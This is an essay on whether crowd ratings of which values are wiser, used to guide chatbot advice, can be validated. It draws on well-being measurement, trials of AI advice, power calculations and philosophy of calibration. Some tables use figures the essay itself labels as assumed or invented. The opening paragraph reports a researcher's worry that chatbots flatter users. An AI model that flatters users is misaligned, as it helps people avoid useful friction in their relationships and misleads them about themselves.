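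Timing matters when checking how a value affects relationships, because a value that teaches people to avoid every quarrel might look wise after a week but foolish after two years. In a news article from Stanford (2026), the researcher Cheng worries that chatbots that flatter their users make it easy to avoid friction with other people, even though friction can be good for a relationship.

People with quite different theories could accept the result if a higher-rated value did better on all four outcomes. But if it reduced regret while damaging friendships, they would disagree about what the study had found.

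### What does a well-being score measure?

Even a committed welfarist has to choose a questionnaire to measure welfare. Psychologists usually defend theirs by *construct validation*. They define what they want to measure, write the questions, and check that the answers fit together and correlate with the things they would expect from background knowledge. The five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale passed partly because its scores correlated 0.43 with ratings from extended interviews with 53 elderly people in Illinois.

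Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept this logic but argue that researchers apply it while avoiding theory. In well-being research, nearly everything correlates with nearly everything else, so two questionnaires can both pass validation even when their results differ on what matters. Answers about life satisfaction track material prosperity more closely, while answers about feelings better track whether people have friends to count on and are treated with respect. Some researchers prefer life satisfaction because it responds more to income, freedom and good government. But if well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, as hedonism holds, those conditions may just affect well-being less than we assumed, and no correlation can settle whether they do.

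The second example is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a list of 20 mood words. It includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness, tranquillity and anxiety. Its developers cut down a long list of English words using *factor analysis*, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, so nobody had to decide which feelings matter most. A trial that used PANAS might miss the peace of mind someone finds in sitting with a grieving friend, and give a high score to a value that makes people feel proud and determined.

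Alexandrova and Haybron also want researchers to assess *normative validity*, which is how far a measure respects the importance of the thing it measures. They ask for little more than a short discussion in each validation article. Some sceptics would want more. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (2023) argues that construct validation can't answer people whose doubts rest on a non-naturalist view of method, roughly the view that empirical research can't settle what is good for a person.

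A test of wisdom ratings may not need a complete theory of well-being. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, on Philosophy of Brains, Alexandrova discusses unaccompanied refugee children in Europe. The children differ, but they generally need safety, sustenance and care, and this modest theory is enough to conclude that their well-being is very low. Researchers could write a similarly modest theory for each context in a moral graph. For grief, they might measure whether the bereaved person felt less alone. I doubt anyone could write a theory for abortion that both sides would accept.

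### People who reason wisely

Psychologists have measured wisdom in people, though not in values, and compared the scores with how those people's lives are going. Grossmann, Na and colleagues (2013), in *A route to well-being*, studied how a random sample of Americans dealt with social conflicts. In research of this kind, participants discuss a conflict and what should be done about it, and trained coders score their answers on qualities such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering other perspectives and looking for a compromise. Higher scorers in the 2013 study were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and dwelt less on what depressed them.

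Progress Focused's *Wisdom is associated with well-being* (2016) reports that intelligence did not predict well-being in a sample of 241 people. In a sample that size, a statistically significant link could be very weak, because any correlation above about 0.13 is significant and a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in well-being.

Brienza, Kung and colleagues, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* (2018), replaced the coders with a questionnaire about how people had reasoned during a specific difficulty at work or with another person. Across 4,463 participants, those who scored higher tended to control their emotions better, be more mindful and better balance cooperating with protecting their own interests. When people instead described in general terms how wise they were, higher scores were either unrelated to this balance or went with less of it.

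Mindfulness and emotional control are closer to skills than to outcomes. Brienza and colleagues also note that balance could be either an outside criterion for wisdom or a central part of it. If it is part of wisdom, its link to their questionnaire shows that the questionnaire measures what they mean by wisdom, but we still don't know whether wisdom benefits anyone.

The scores are not very stable either. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports that the questionnaire correlated 0.48 with itself over two years, and 0.19 to 0.39 with other wisdom measures. Even at 0.39, two measures share only 15% of their variation. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, warn that these measures rest on different definitions and that the choice of measure may strongly influence the results. The choice seems to matter for well-being. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes an interview in which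 people discuss their strengths and weaknesses as a friend, and raters score how wisely they see themselves. Those scores had zero correlation with well-being.

*Wisdom and Life Purpose as Predictors of Mental Well-Being* measured everything at one time, so despite the word "predictors" in its title, it can't show whether wisdom or well-being came first. People who are already content may find it easier to see both sides of a quarrel. To rule that out, researchers have to try to increase people's wisdom and then measure their well-being later.

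### Trials of advice from chatbots

Trials of AI advice randomly assign people to different conversations. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest relevant trial, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the trial, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

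The advice group's well-being was no better than the hobby group's. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower on a combined scale. At the follow-up it scored 0.02 lower, with a margin of error from 0.07 below the hobby group to 0.04 above it. The researchers built the scale by factor analysis from ten questionnaires, including PANAS, so Alexandrova and Haybron's criticism applies to it. But the ten also cover depression and anxiety, which fills some of the gaps that PANAS leaves.

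People who followed the advice did improve more than people who ignored it, by 0.11, but this doesn't show that the advice worked. People who followed advice about their hobbies improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Any study that compares people who chose a value with people who didn't has the same problem.

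This trial involved a single conversation, participants reported their own behaviour, and a filter blocked harmful messages. Other trials have found gains. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that brief chats raised people's happiness at that moment more than journaling did. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports what it calls preliminary evidence that an app built to support well-being helped its users.

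At least one trial has measured regret. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days, to test whether a chatbot that used personal information would affect people differently. Among other things, they asked participants whether they regretted what they had disclosed to it. Several changes over the five days, such as how close people felt to the chatbot, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Without a control group, researchers could mistake such changes for effects of whatever they were testing.

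None of these trials compared advice based on one value with advice based on another, so none of them tests a wisdom rating.

### Assigning two values at random

A trial of whether the ratings predict how people fare could recruit people who face a hard decision, such as whether to move for a job. Half, chosen at random, would talk to a chatbot that follows the Full Options card, and the rest would talk to the same chatbot following Own Words. Six months later, an interviewer who didn't know which card each person's chatbot had followed would ask how much they regretted the decision. The trial would test the ratings as a guide for chatbots, as their designers intended, but not whether people do well to live by Own Words themselves.

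Suppose the wiser value lowers regret by 0.2 *standard deviations*, the usual unit for how much people differ from one another. This is a small effect. The typical person in the better group would have less regret than 58% of the other group. The number of people needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its *power*). The study would need more people than this, because some will ignore the advice and others will drop out before the six months are up.

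| Situation (assumed figures) | Difference between the groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the advice and stays in the trial | 0.20 | about 390 |
| 75% follow it and the rest are unaffected | 0.15 | about 700 |
| 75% follow it and 20% of participants drop out | 0.15 | about 870 |

Measuring several outcomes also raises the number of people needed, since each outcome adds another chance of a false alarm. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30 with at least 90% power. The formula above gives about 234 per group for a single outcome at that power, and they needed more partly because they corrected for testing many outcomes. They aimed for about 1,140 people in total and ended up with 992.

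One pair of values provides only one test of the ratings. A stronger study would use twelve discriminating pairs, with 200 people per pair (2,400 in total), and count how often the higher-rated value led to less regret. If the ratings did not predict regret, the higher-rated value would win in at least ten pairs only about 2% of the time. If it lowered regret by 0.2 in every pair, it would win in about eleven. The higher-rated value is the less common one in each of these pairs, so ten or more wins would be strong evidence of incremental validity, meaning that the ratings improve predictions of regret beyond prevalence alone.

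### If the trial finds no difference

A null result from the single-pair trial would not rule out a small effect. With 392 people per group, the margin of error is ±0.14, so an observed difference of zero would rule out an effect of 0.2 but not one of 0.1. Even a small reduction in regret could matter a great deal for a chatbot with millions of users.

The researchers should next check whether the two chatbots gave different advice. GPT-4o and its successors have default ways of responding, and a card may change their tone more than their suggestions. Readers who don't know which card a chatbot was using could try to guess it from the transcripts. If they can't, the trial didn't compare two different values in practice. The researchers should also check how many people followed the advice.

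If the advice differed and people followed it, the rating did not predict regret for that pair. The two values may be equally good for someone facing a hard decision, and the 70% who called Own Words wiser may have been responding to the story or to a fashionable ideal. A defender of the ratings could also argue that regret was the wrong outcome to measure, since Own Words helps people understand themselves rather than feel satisfied. That may be true, but they could say so after any null result. The researchers should have to state which outcome each value is supposed to improve, and why, before the trial begins.

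If the people advised by Own Words regretted their decisions more, that would be harder to explain away than finding no benefit. A weak effect, a small sample or advice that nobody followed can all hide a benefit, but they don't usually produce harm. The raters would have admired a value that, at least from a chatbot, left people less happy with their decisions than the common value did.

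## If every standard rests on judgment, is validation circular?

A trial that tests wisdom ratings against regret relies on someone's judgment that regret matters. A panel relies on a judgment about who the experts are. A sceptic could say that researchers who use such criteria only ever check judgments against other judgments:

1. To show that the ratings track wisdom, we have to compare them with a criterion.
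2. The comparison is worth something only if we have reason to think that the criterion tracks wisdom.
3. No instrument gives a reading of wisdom, so we can trust a criterion only because someone judges it to be a good sign of wisdom.
4. Judgments about what is wise are the very thing we are testing.
5. Every validation therefore assumes what it is supposed to establish.

McGrath's objection to moral experts applies this argument to one criterion, and the sceptic extends it to all of them.

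Steps 2 and 4 are open to doubt. Step 2 may be too strict, since a criterion that is often wrong can still be informative if its errors have different causes than the ratings' errors. Step 4 treats all judgments about wisdom as one kind, but a stranger's reaction to a short story and a widow's opinion about which friends helped her come from different people with different evidence.

### Cummins's dilemma

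The philosopher Robert Cummins applied a sharper version of the argument to *intuitions*, the immediate judgments about cases that philosophers use as evidence, such as the judgment that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (Cummins, 1998) starts from a comparison with science, where researchers adjust theories to fit observations and sometimes dismiss an observation as noise. They can rely on observations because they can calibrate their instruments. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins says the right answer was to point the telescope at something of known size, shape and colour and see what distortions it introduced.

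Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* sets out what Cummins requires of an answer key for intuitions. The key has to cover the same subject as the intuitions, but it can't come from them or from any other source that needs calibration, such as expert intuitions. It also can't consist of cases on which everyone already agrees, because the test would then be pointless. Only a complete theory of the subject could meet all these conditions, and anyone who had one could use it to answer every question directly. Cummins concludes that intuition is useless as evidence because "it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

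The same dilemma seems to apply to wisdom ratings. If researchers had a complete theory of wisdom, they could check the ratings against it, but they could also train the chatbot on the theory and wouldn't need the 500 raters. Without such a theory, they can't check the ratings.

Irikefe replies that these conditions would also disqualify eyesight. An eye specialist tests a patient's vision with a chart, but the specialist needs working eyes to know what the chart shows. Another specialist may have tested those eyes, and so on, until the chain reaches a pair of eyes that nobody tested, yet we don't conclude that eyesight is useless. Even the known sizes and shapes in the telescope example came from observers who could have been wrong.

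Galileo's position was weaker than Cummins suggests. Irikefe cites the philosopher Edouard Machery, who points out that Galileo could check the telescope against towers on earth but not craters on the moon. His opponents argued that the telescope might behave differently when pointed at the sky.

Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, describe how researchers can check an instrument where they have answers, then use a theory of how it works to argue that it should also work where they don't. With the telescope, they can check its views of towers, and optics gives them reason to expect lenses to bend moonlight as they bend light from a tower. This escapes the dilemma because a partial answer key lets researchers check the instrument and still leaves something to learn.

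Wisdom ratings have easy cases too. Nearly all raters would presumably say that someone who gave up cruelty had become wiser. But researchers lack a theory explaining why a crowd that is right about cruelty should also be right about Full Options and Own Words. Weinberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about philosophers' intuitions. They think nobody can calibrate those intuitions well now, but somebody might in future.

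Irikefe is more hopeful. He argues that we judge philosophers' cases with the same skill we use in daily life to tell whether an action is kind or whether a friend knows something. The skill should therefore carry over to cases that could easily happen in the world as it is, even if they are improbable. Winning a lottery is very unlikely, but it would take only a few balls falling differently, whereas a person splitting into two would require different laws of biology.

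The situations in a moral graph are ordinary in this sense, which counts in its favour. But abortion and homework are still difficult, because people give different weight to the same familiar goods, and practice in recognising kindness doesn't tell anyone how much weight kindness should have. Irikefe also lets experiments settle any case, and those he cites mostly measure agreement. In one, roughly 70% to 90% of people in 23 countries gave the answer philosophers expected when asked whether a man in a story knows something. Similar agreement about wisdom could still come from a shared bias.

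### Raters who risk nothing

Irikefe also answers the philosopher Avner Baz, who thinks events correct our everyday judgments in a way they never correct our answers to philosophers' thought experiments. If I tell you a colleague knows the way and she gets you lost, you can complain to me. Someone who gives an odd answer to a thought experiment risks only disagreeing with other philosophers.

People who rate stories about wisdom risk even less than that. A rater who wrongly calls a value wiser will probably never learn of the mistake, while someone who lives by that value may lose a friend. This is a reason to prefer the testimony of people who have lived by a value to the opinions of people who have only read about it.

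Irikefe objects that having something at stake can also make people less reliable. Researchers showed almost 700 Americans photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations, one of them clearly half empty, and asked which crowd was larger. Among Donald Trump's voters, 15% chose the half-empty picture, which showed his inauguration, compared with 3% of people who had not voted. Someone who has given up a career for a value may be similarly unwilling to see the value's drawbacks.

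His other evidence is that people who approve of pushing the man off the footbridge also judge business misconduct more leniently, so answers to stories are related to everyday morality. But the researchers measured leniency with a questionnaire too, and the correlation was 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

### Thermometers before anyone knew the temperature

Temperature once posed the same problem as wisdom. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang (not Ruth Chang, who influenced the moral graph) tells the story in a 2004 book. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the book, explains the difficulty. A mercury thermometer shows the height of a column, so we need to know how mercury expands as it warms to convert the height into a temperature. To find that out, we would have to measure the temperature in some other way.

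The choice of liquid made a large difference. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, then when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water reads 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published a test for choosing between thermometer fluids. He mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated the temperature the mixture should reach. Where his calculation gave 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he declared mercury the natural choice. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton denied this, and settling the dispute would have required a thermometer that both men trusted. A researcher who validates wisdom ratings against a panel faces the same problem when they have to defend the panel.

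In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a test for thermometers that needed almost no theory. If a thing has only one temperature at a time, thermometers of the same type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

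The stories in the moral graph correspond to the glass in Regnault's thermometers. Researchers could ask four writers to each write a story about the move from Full Options to Own Words, then give each story to a different group of raters. If the share who say "wiser" ranged from 45% to 80% depending on the writer, the ratings would fail Regnault's test, which requires no outside standard of wisdom.

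Passing would prove less, because the test measures only reliability. Chang points out that several types of thermometer might each have been consistent but disagreed with one another, or that no type might have passed.

People can also use a standard to correct the judgments that led them to accept it. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang explains that people first accepted the thermoscope, a tube of liquid without a scale, because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Later they trusted it over their own skin. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a lukewarm bucket, the first hand feels cold and the second feels warm, while the thermoscope gives a single reading. In the process Chang calls *epistemic iteration*, people start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to investigate, and then use what they learn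 to correct it.

Researchers could treat crowd ratings the same way. They might find that raters who have lived by both values give steadier answers than other raters, whichever story they read. They could then let those raters overrule the crowd, even though the researchers first trusted them because the crowd mostly agreed with them.

However, Chang measures the progress of iteration by virtues such as consistency and precision, because he thinks truth "cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement", according to NYU's notes on his later chapters. He doesn't claim that iteration brings us closer to the truth. Generations of duellists could have made the code of honour more consistent and precise without making it any wiser. Chang also accepts that iteration can reach a dead end, as alchemy did.

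One of Chang's examples seems to favour the sceptic. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, but according to NYU's notes on the episode, Chang finds each of them as poorly established as Wedgwood's. The other methods' main strength was that they agreed with one another.

### Can agreement show more than coherence?

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts this history but thinks that agreement among methods can be evidence about the world. His main example is Avogadro's number, the count of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from the jittering of tiny grains in liquid. Other estimates came from Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge on an electron and from the blue of the sky. These methods rely on different theories, so a mistake in one theory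 should not have produced a number that matched the others. Isaac concludes that the number is a stable feature of the world, even if our descriptions of it turn out to be wrong.

This would be the best possible answer to the sceptic, but Isaac limits it to methods that measure how far apart things are, which excludes methods that only rank them. The arrows in a moral graph show which of two values is wiser, but not by how much (a rating of 80% is the share of people who agreed). Two methods that each choose between two values will match by luck half the time, while methods that produce a number with several digits almost never will. Agreement about which value is wiser can still count as evidence, but each case counts for much less.

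### A network of predictions

Construct validation, the usual defence of well-being questionnaires, goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). In it, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to validate a test when no single criterion was good enough. They proposed checking as many as possible of a theory's predictions about the quality being measured, including what causes it, what it affects and what is unrelated to it. They called this web of predictions a *nomological network*.

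A network of predictions for wisdom ratings might include that people who have lived by both values agree with the crowd more often than others do. It might also include that few people who adopt a higher-rated value return to their old one, and that a story told in reverse persuades far fewer raters. No single prediction is the criterion, so doubts about any one of them weaken the case for the ratings only somewhat.

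Cronbach and Meehl also answered the worry about starting from fallible judgments. Early intelligence tests gained acceptance partly because their scores agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. Later, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists would have asked what had misled the teachers rather than thrown out the test. Teachers' opinions had been the original standard, but by then the test had enough other support to outweigh them. Half a century before Chang's book, Cronbach and Meehl compared this to the way thermometers came to be trusted over the sense of touch.

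Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test may not measure the quality, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have gone badly. A defender of the ratings can blame the theory or the experiment every time. Successful predictions can be ambiguous too. Alexandrova and Haybron complain that nearly everything in well-being research correlates with nearly everything else, and the same problem arises here. If the theory that the ratings track popularity predicts the same result as the theory that they track wisdom, a success supports both.

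Researchers who test AI systems have recently taken up this approach. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that many harms from automated decisions come from a mismatch between a quality and the stand-in a system uses for it. For instance, a tool meant to predict whether someone will commit another crime may instead predict whether the police will arrest them again.

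Wallach and other colleagues proposed in 2024, in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, that evaluators keep four things apart. These are the broad idea, the exact definition, the instrument, and the individual measurements. The moral graph fits this scheme well:

| Level | In the moral graph |
|---|---|
| Broad idea | Some values are wiser than others |
| Exact definition | Someone who has learned the new value no longer needs to choose by the old one |
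| Instrument | A story written by GPT-4, two cards, and the question whether the character became wiser |
| Measurement | 70% of raters said yes |

The circularity argument applies mostly to the step from the broad idea to the exact definition, which nobody can check without a view about wisdom. The step from the definition to the instrument is easier to test. Researchers can ask raters to explain a "yes" in their own words and count how many mention anything like no longer needing the old value. If most say that the character sounded happier, researchers can conclude, without settling what wisdom is, that the instrument doesn't measure what the definition describes.

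AI evaluators often neglect such checks. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 published tests of language models. They found recurring problems in how the tests defined the quality they measured, chose tasks and scored answers, and concluded that these problems weakened the claims based on the results.

### Beliefs that support one another

Philosophers have a method of justification that doesn't start from a foundation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as testing some of our beliefs against others, looking for mutual support, and revising at any level when beliefs conflict. Someone might start with the judgment that it is better to sit with a grieving friend than to cheer him up, and with the principle that a good friend relieves suffering, which seem to conflict. She might decide that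 company relieves more suffering than jokes do, or that a good friend sometimes shares suffering instead of relieving it. Either way, her beliefs are better supported than before.

On this view, step 2 of the sceptic's argument is wrong about how justification works. A good fit between the criterion, the ratings and our other beliefs is itself a reason to trust all of them, so we don't need a reason to trust the criterion before we make the comparison.

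The method doesn't have to include every judgment. John Rawls, who made it well known, left out judgments that people make with little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Other philosophers are more permissive, and a later version of the encyclopedia's entry describes a view that allows any opinion. A team that wanted to follow Rawls could decide before looking at its ratings to drop, for example, raters who say they were unsure or upset.

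A set of beliefs can support one another and still be wrong. A gentleman in 1800 might have believed, for example, that an insult damages a man's honour, that honour is worth risking death for, and that nobody can rely on a man who won't defend his honour. Cummins objected that reflective equilibrium has the same form as scientific method but lacks calibrated observations.

Norman Daniels offered a partial remedy in a 1979 paper on what he called *wide* reflective equilibrium. He wanted people to test their moral principles against background theories, such as theories about persons and societies. These theories must rest to a significant degree on different moral judgments from the ones behind the principles. The duellist would then have to consider how men keep their word in countries without duels, a question his beliefs about honour can't settle. Mutual support is much better evidence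 when Daniels's condition is met, but much of that improvement depends on the judgments being different.

### Reasoning in transitions

Charles Taylor goes further and does without a criterion. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he calls practical reasoning "a reasoning in transitions". We only need to show that moving from an earlier view to a new one was a gain, not that the new view is absolutely correct. The move is a gain if it resolves a contradiction or confusion in the earlier view, or takes account of something that view left out. Taylor compares this to someone who walks into a room, sees something astonishing, rubs his eyes and looks again. He trusts the second look because he knows he has removed a source of error, and he doesn't need anyone else to confirm it.

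Suppose a man who used to cheer up his grieving friends realizes that he did it partly because their sadness made him uncomfortable. For the story to run in reverse, he would have to forget this or give in to pressure. This asymmetry is our reason for thinking that he learned something, and it is why reversing a story is a good test. If a reversed story persuades raters equally well without any forgetting or pressure, the original change probably wasn't a gain in Taylor's sense.

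The account also answers a complaint by Edelman and colleagues about models that record only what people prefer. Such a model represents society's turn against slavery as one preference replacing another. Because it leaves out the reasons for the change, it gives little basis for telling moral progress from an arbitrary shift.

But people who join a sect also say that a confusion has cleared up and that they now see what they used to ignore. They may be as sincere as the man who learned to sit with his friends. Taylor's account explains what a gain consists of, but we still have to judge whether someone's description of their own change is accurate.

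A second limit affects the moral graph in particular. Taylor's argument is about people who have made a change themselves, but the raters mostly read about one, in a story that GPT-4 has framed as a gain. A rater who says yes may be responding to that framing, without any evidence that the change would really be a gain. Taylor's argument therefore supports the method's definition of wisdom better than it supports the ratings.

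### When a circle does harm

Each of these replies works only if some of the judgments can go wrong separately. To calculate how much that separation helps, suppose three criteria all favour the value that the crowd rated wiser. If the ratings track wisdom, say each criterion agrees with them with probability 0.8. If the ratings track popularity and the criteria don't, each criterion agrees by luck, with probability 0.5.

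One agreement then multiplies the odds that the ratings track wisdom by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. Three independent agreements multiply them by 1.6³, or about 4.1. If the second and third criteria duplicate the first, the factor stays at 1.6. If the criteria follow popularity, they would often agree with popular ratings even if those ratings didn't track wisdom, say with probability 0.75. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.75, or about 1.07.

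| Three criteria that all agree (assumed figures) | Chance if ratings track wisdom | Chance if ratings track popularity | Odds multiply by | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another and of popularity | 0.51 | 0.13 | 4.1 | 80% |
| Second and third copy the first half the time | 0.65 | 0.28 | 2.3 | 70% |
| Second and third always copy the first | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 62% |
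| Each follows popularity | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1.2 | 55% |

The last row shows the harmful kind of circularity. The criteria look separate, and no panel or survey copied another, but they all share a source of error with the ratings. It would take about 22 such criteria, all in agreement, to match three independent ones.

Even good criteria provide little evidence if there are only a few of them. Each disagreement multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, so if two independent criteria agree with the ratings and one doesn't, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.02. Researchers who reported only the two that agreed could claim a factor of 2.6.

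AI evaluation has a version of the same problem. Developers often use one language model to grade another, and sometimes use several as judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, independent mistakes would match about a third of the time. A panel of language models would therefore be a poor criterion for ratings that rest on GPT-4's stories.

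### Wisdom and prevalence in one matrix

Researchers can look for a shared source of error directly. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two qualities with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, which they called the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Two measures of the same quality should correlate even when the methods differ, which is *convergent validity*. Measures of different qualities should correlate less, even when the method is the same, which is *discriminant validity*.

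For the moral graph, the two qualities could be wisdom and prevalence, and the two methods a crowd and a panel. Suppose there are 100 transitions. The crowd supplies a wisdom rating and a prevalence score for each one, where prevalence is the new value's share minus the old one's. The panel judges wisdom from the cards alone and separately estimates how common each value is among the public. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

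| Supporting pattern (invented figures) | Crowd: wisdom | Crowd: prevalence | Panel: wisdom | Panel: prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd: wisdom | (0.85) | | | |
| Crowd: prevalence | 0.30 | (0.90) | | |
| Panel: wisdom | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Panel: prevalence | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.85) |

The crowd's wisdom scores correlate at 0.60 with the panel's. That is well above the crowd's wisdom scores' correlation with its prevalence scores (0.30) or with the panel's estimates of prevalence (0.20). The two groups seem to be responding to something in common other than popularity.

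| Refuting pattern (invented figures) | Crowd: wisdom | Crowd: prevalence | Panel: wisdom | Panel: prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd: wisdom | (0.85) | | | |
| Crowd: prevalence | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Panel: wisdom | 0.60 | 0.65 | (0.80) | |
| Panel: prevalence | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | (0.85) |

The crowd's and the panel's verdicts on wisdom again correlate at 0.60, and a researcher who published only that figure would report the same success. But the panel's verdicts on wisdom correlate better with how common the values are (0.65) than with the crowd's verdicts on wisdom. The crowd's wisdom scores also correlate at 0.75 with its prevalence scores. If we hold the crowd's prevalence scores constant, the correlation between the crowd and the panel on wisdom falls from 0.60 to 0.22, compared with 0.58 in the supporting pattern. The ratings may contain a little information about wisdom,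 but they have failed as a measure of something distinct from popularity. The 0.99 correlation between the two emotional intelligence keys had no comparison correlations like these to put it in context.

The matrix can reveal a source of error only if that source has a row. A persuasive story that both groups had read would also produce the supporting pattern, which is why the panel in the example sees only the cards. Shared admiration for fashionable ideals would produce it too, so researchers should add a third quality to the matrix, the share of people who would be proud to hold each value.

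### Three meanings of "valid"

Regnault's test assumed that a thing has only one temperature at a time. Whether a transition has only one right verdict depends on the nature of morality, and the answer affects what it would mean for the ratings to be valid.

| Position | The ratings are valid if they match | Evidence that would count | Evidence that would count for little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Facts about which value is wiser, whatever anyone thinks | Agreement among judges whose errors have different causes | Fit with one society's standards |
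| Constructivist | What people would conclude through a suitable process of reasoning | The verdicts of raters with more time, better information and experience of both values | An expert's verdict without reasons that others could accept |
| Relativist | The standards of the raters' own society | Repeated surveys and consensus analysis within that society | Agreement with other societies |

The circularity argument troubles moral realists most, because on their view everyone could be wrong. They can still use reflective equilibrium. Ronzoni and Valentini defend a version that treats intuitions as possible reflections of an independent moral reality, so some of them may be false. Realists would want panels, other cultures and later generations to agree, and would discount any agreement that a shared history could explain.

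A *constructivist* thinks the right process of judgment determines which value is wiser, so they do not object to a standard made of judgments. A quick rating can still be wrong. If 70% of raters call Own Words wiser after two minutes, but only 45% of them do after a weekend of hearing both sides from people who have tried both values, a constructivist would say the first figure was not valid. The sceptic can then ask who decided that a weekend was the right process. Another constructivist might want a month, or might insist on including the friends who received the advice, and they would have to settle that dispute by judgment.

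Circularity is least of a problem for a relativist. She could count ratings of duelling from 1800 as valid because they would report what that society thought wise. She would accept Regnault's test within one country, but would see no error if raters in Peru and Japan disagreed. She could still find ratings invalid, for example if people said "wiser" because GPT-4 told the story well, when their own standards favoured the old value.

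So the three would disagree about cross-cultural surveys, but all of them have reason to accept a few other tests. On any theory, a rater contradicts himself if he says one character became wiser by moving from Full Options to Own Words and another became wiser by moving back for no new reason. A "yes" that depends on a false belief about what grieving people want is also flawed on any theory. All three could also follow people who adopted the higher-rated value and see whether they returned to their old one. The realist would give that test the least weight, since she thinks a whole society can live contentedly by a mistake, as the free citizens of slave-owning societies did.
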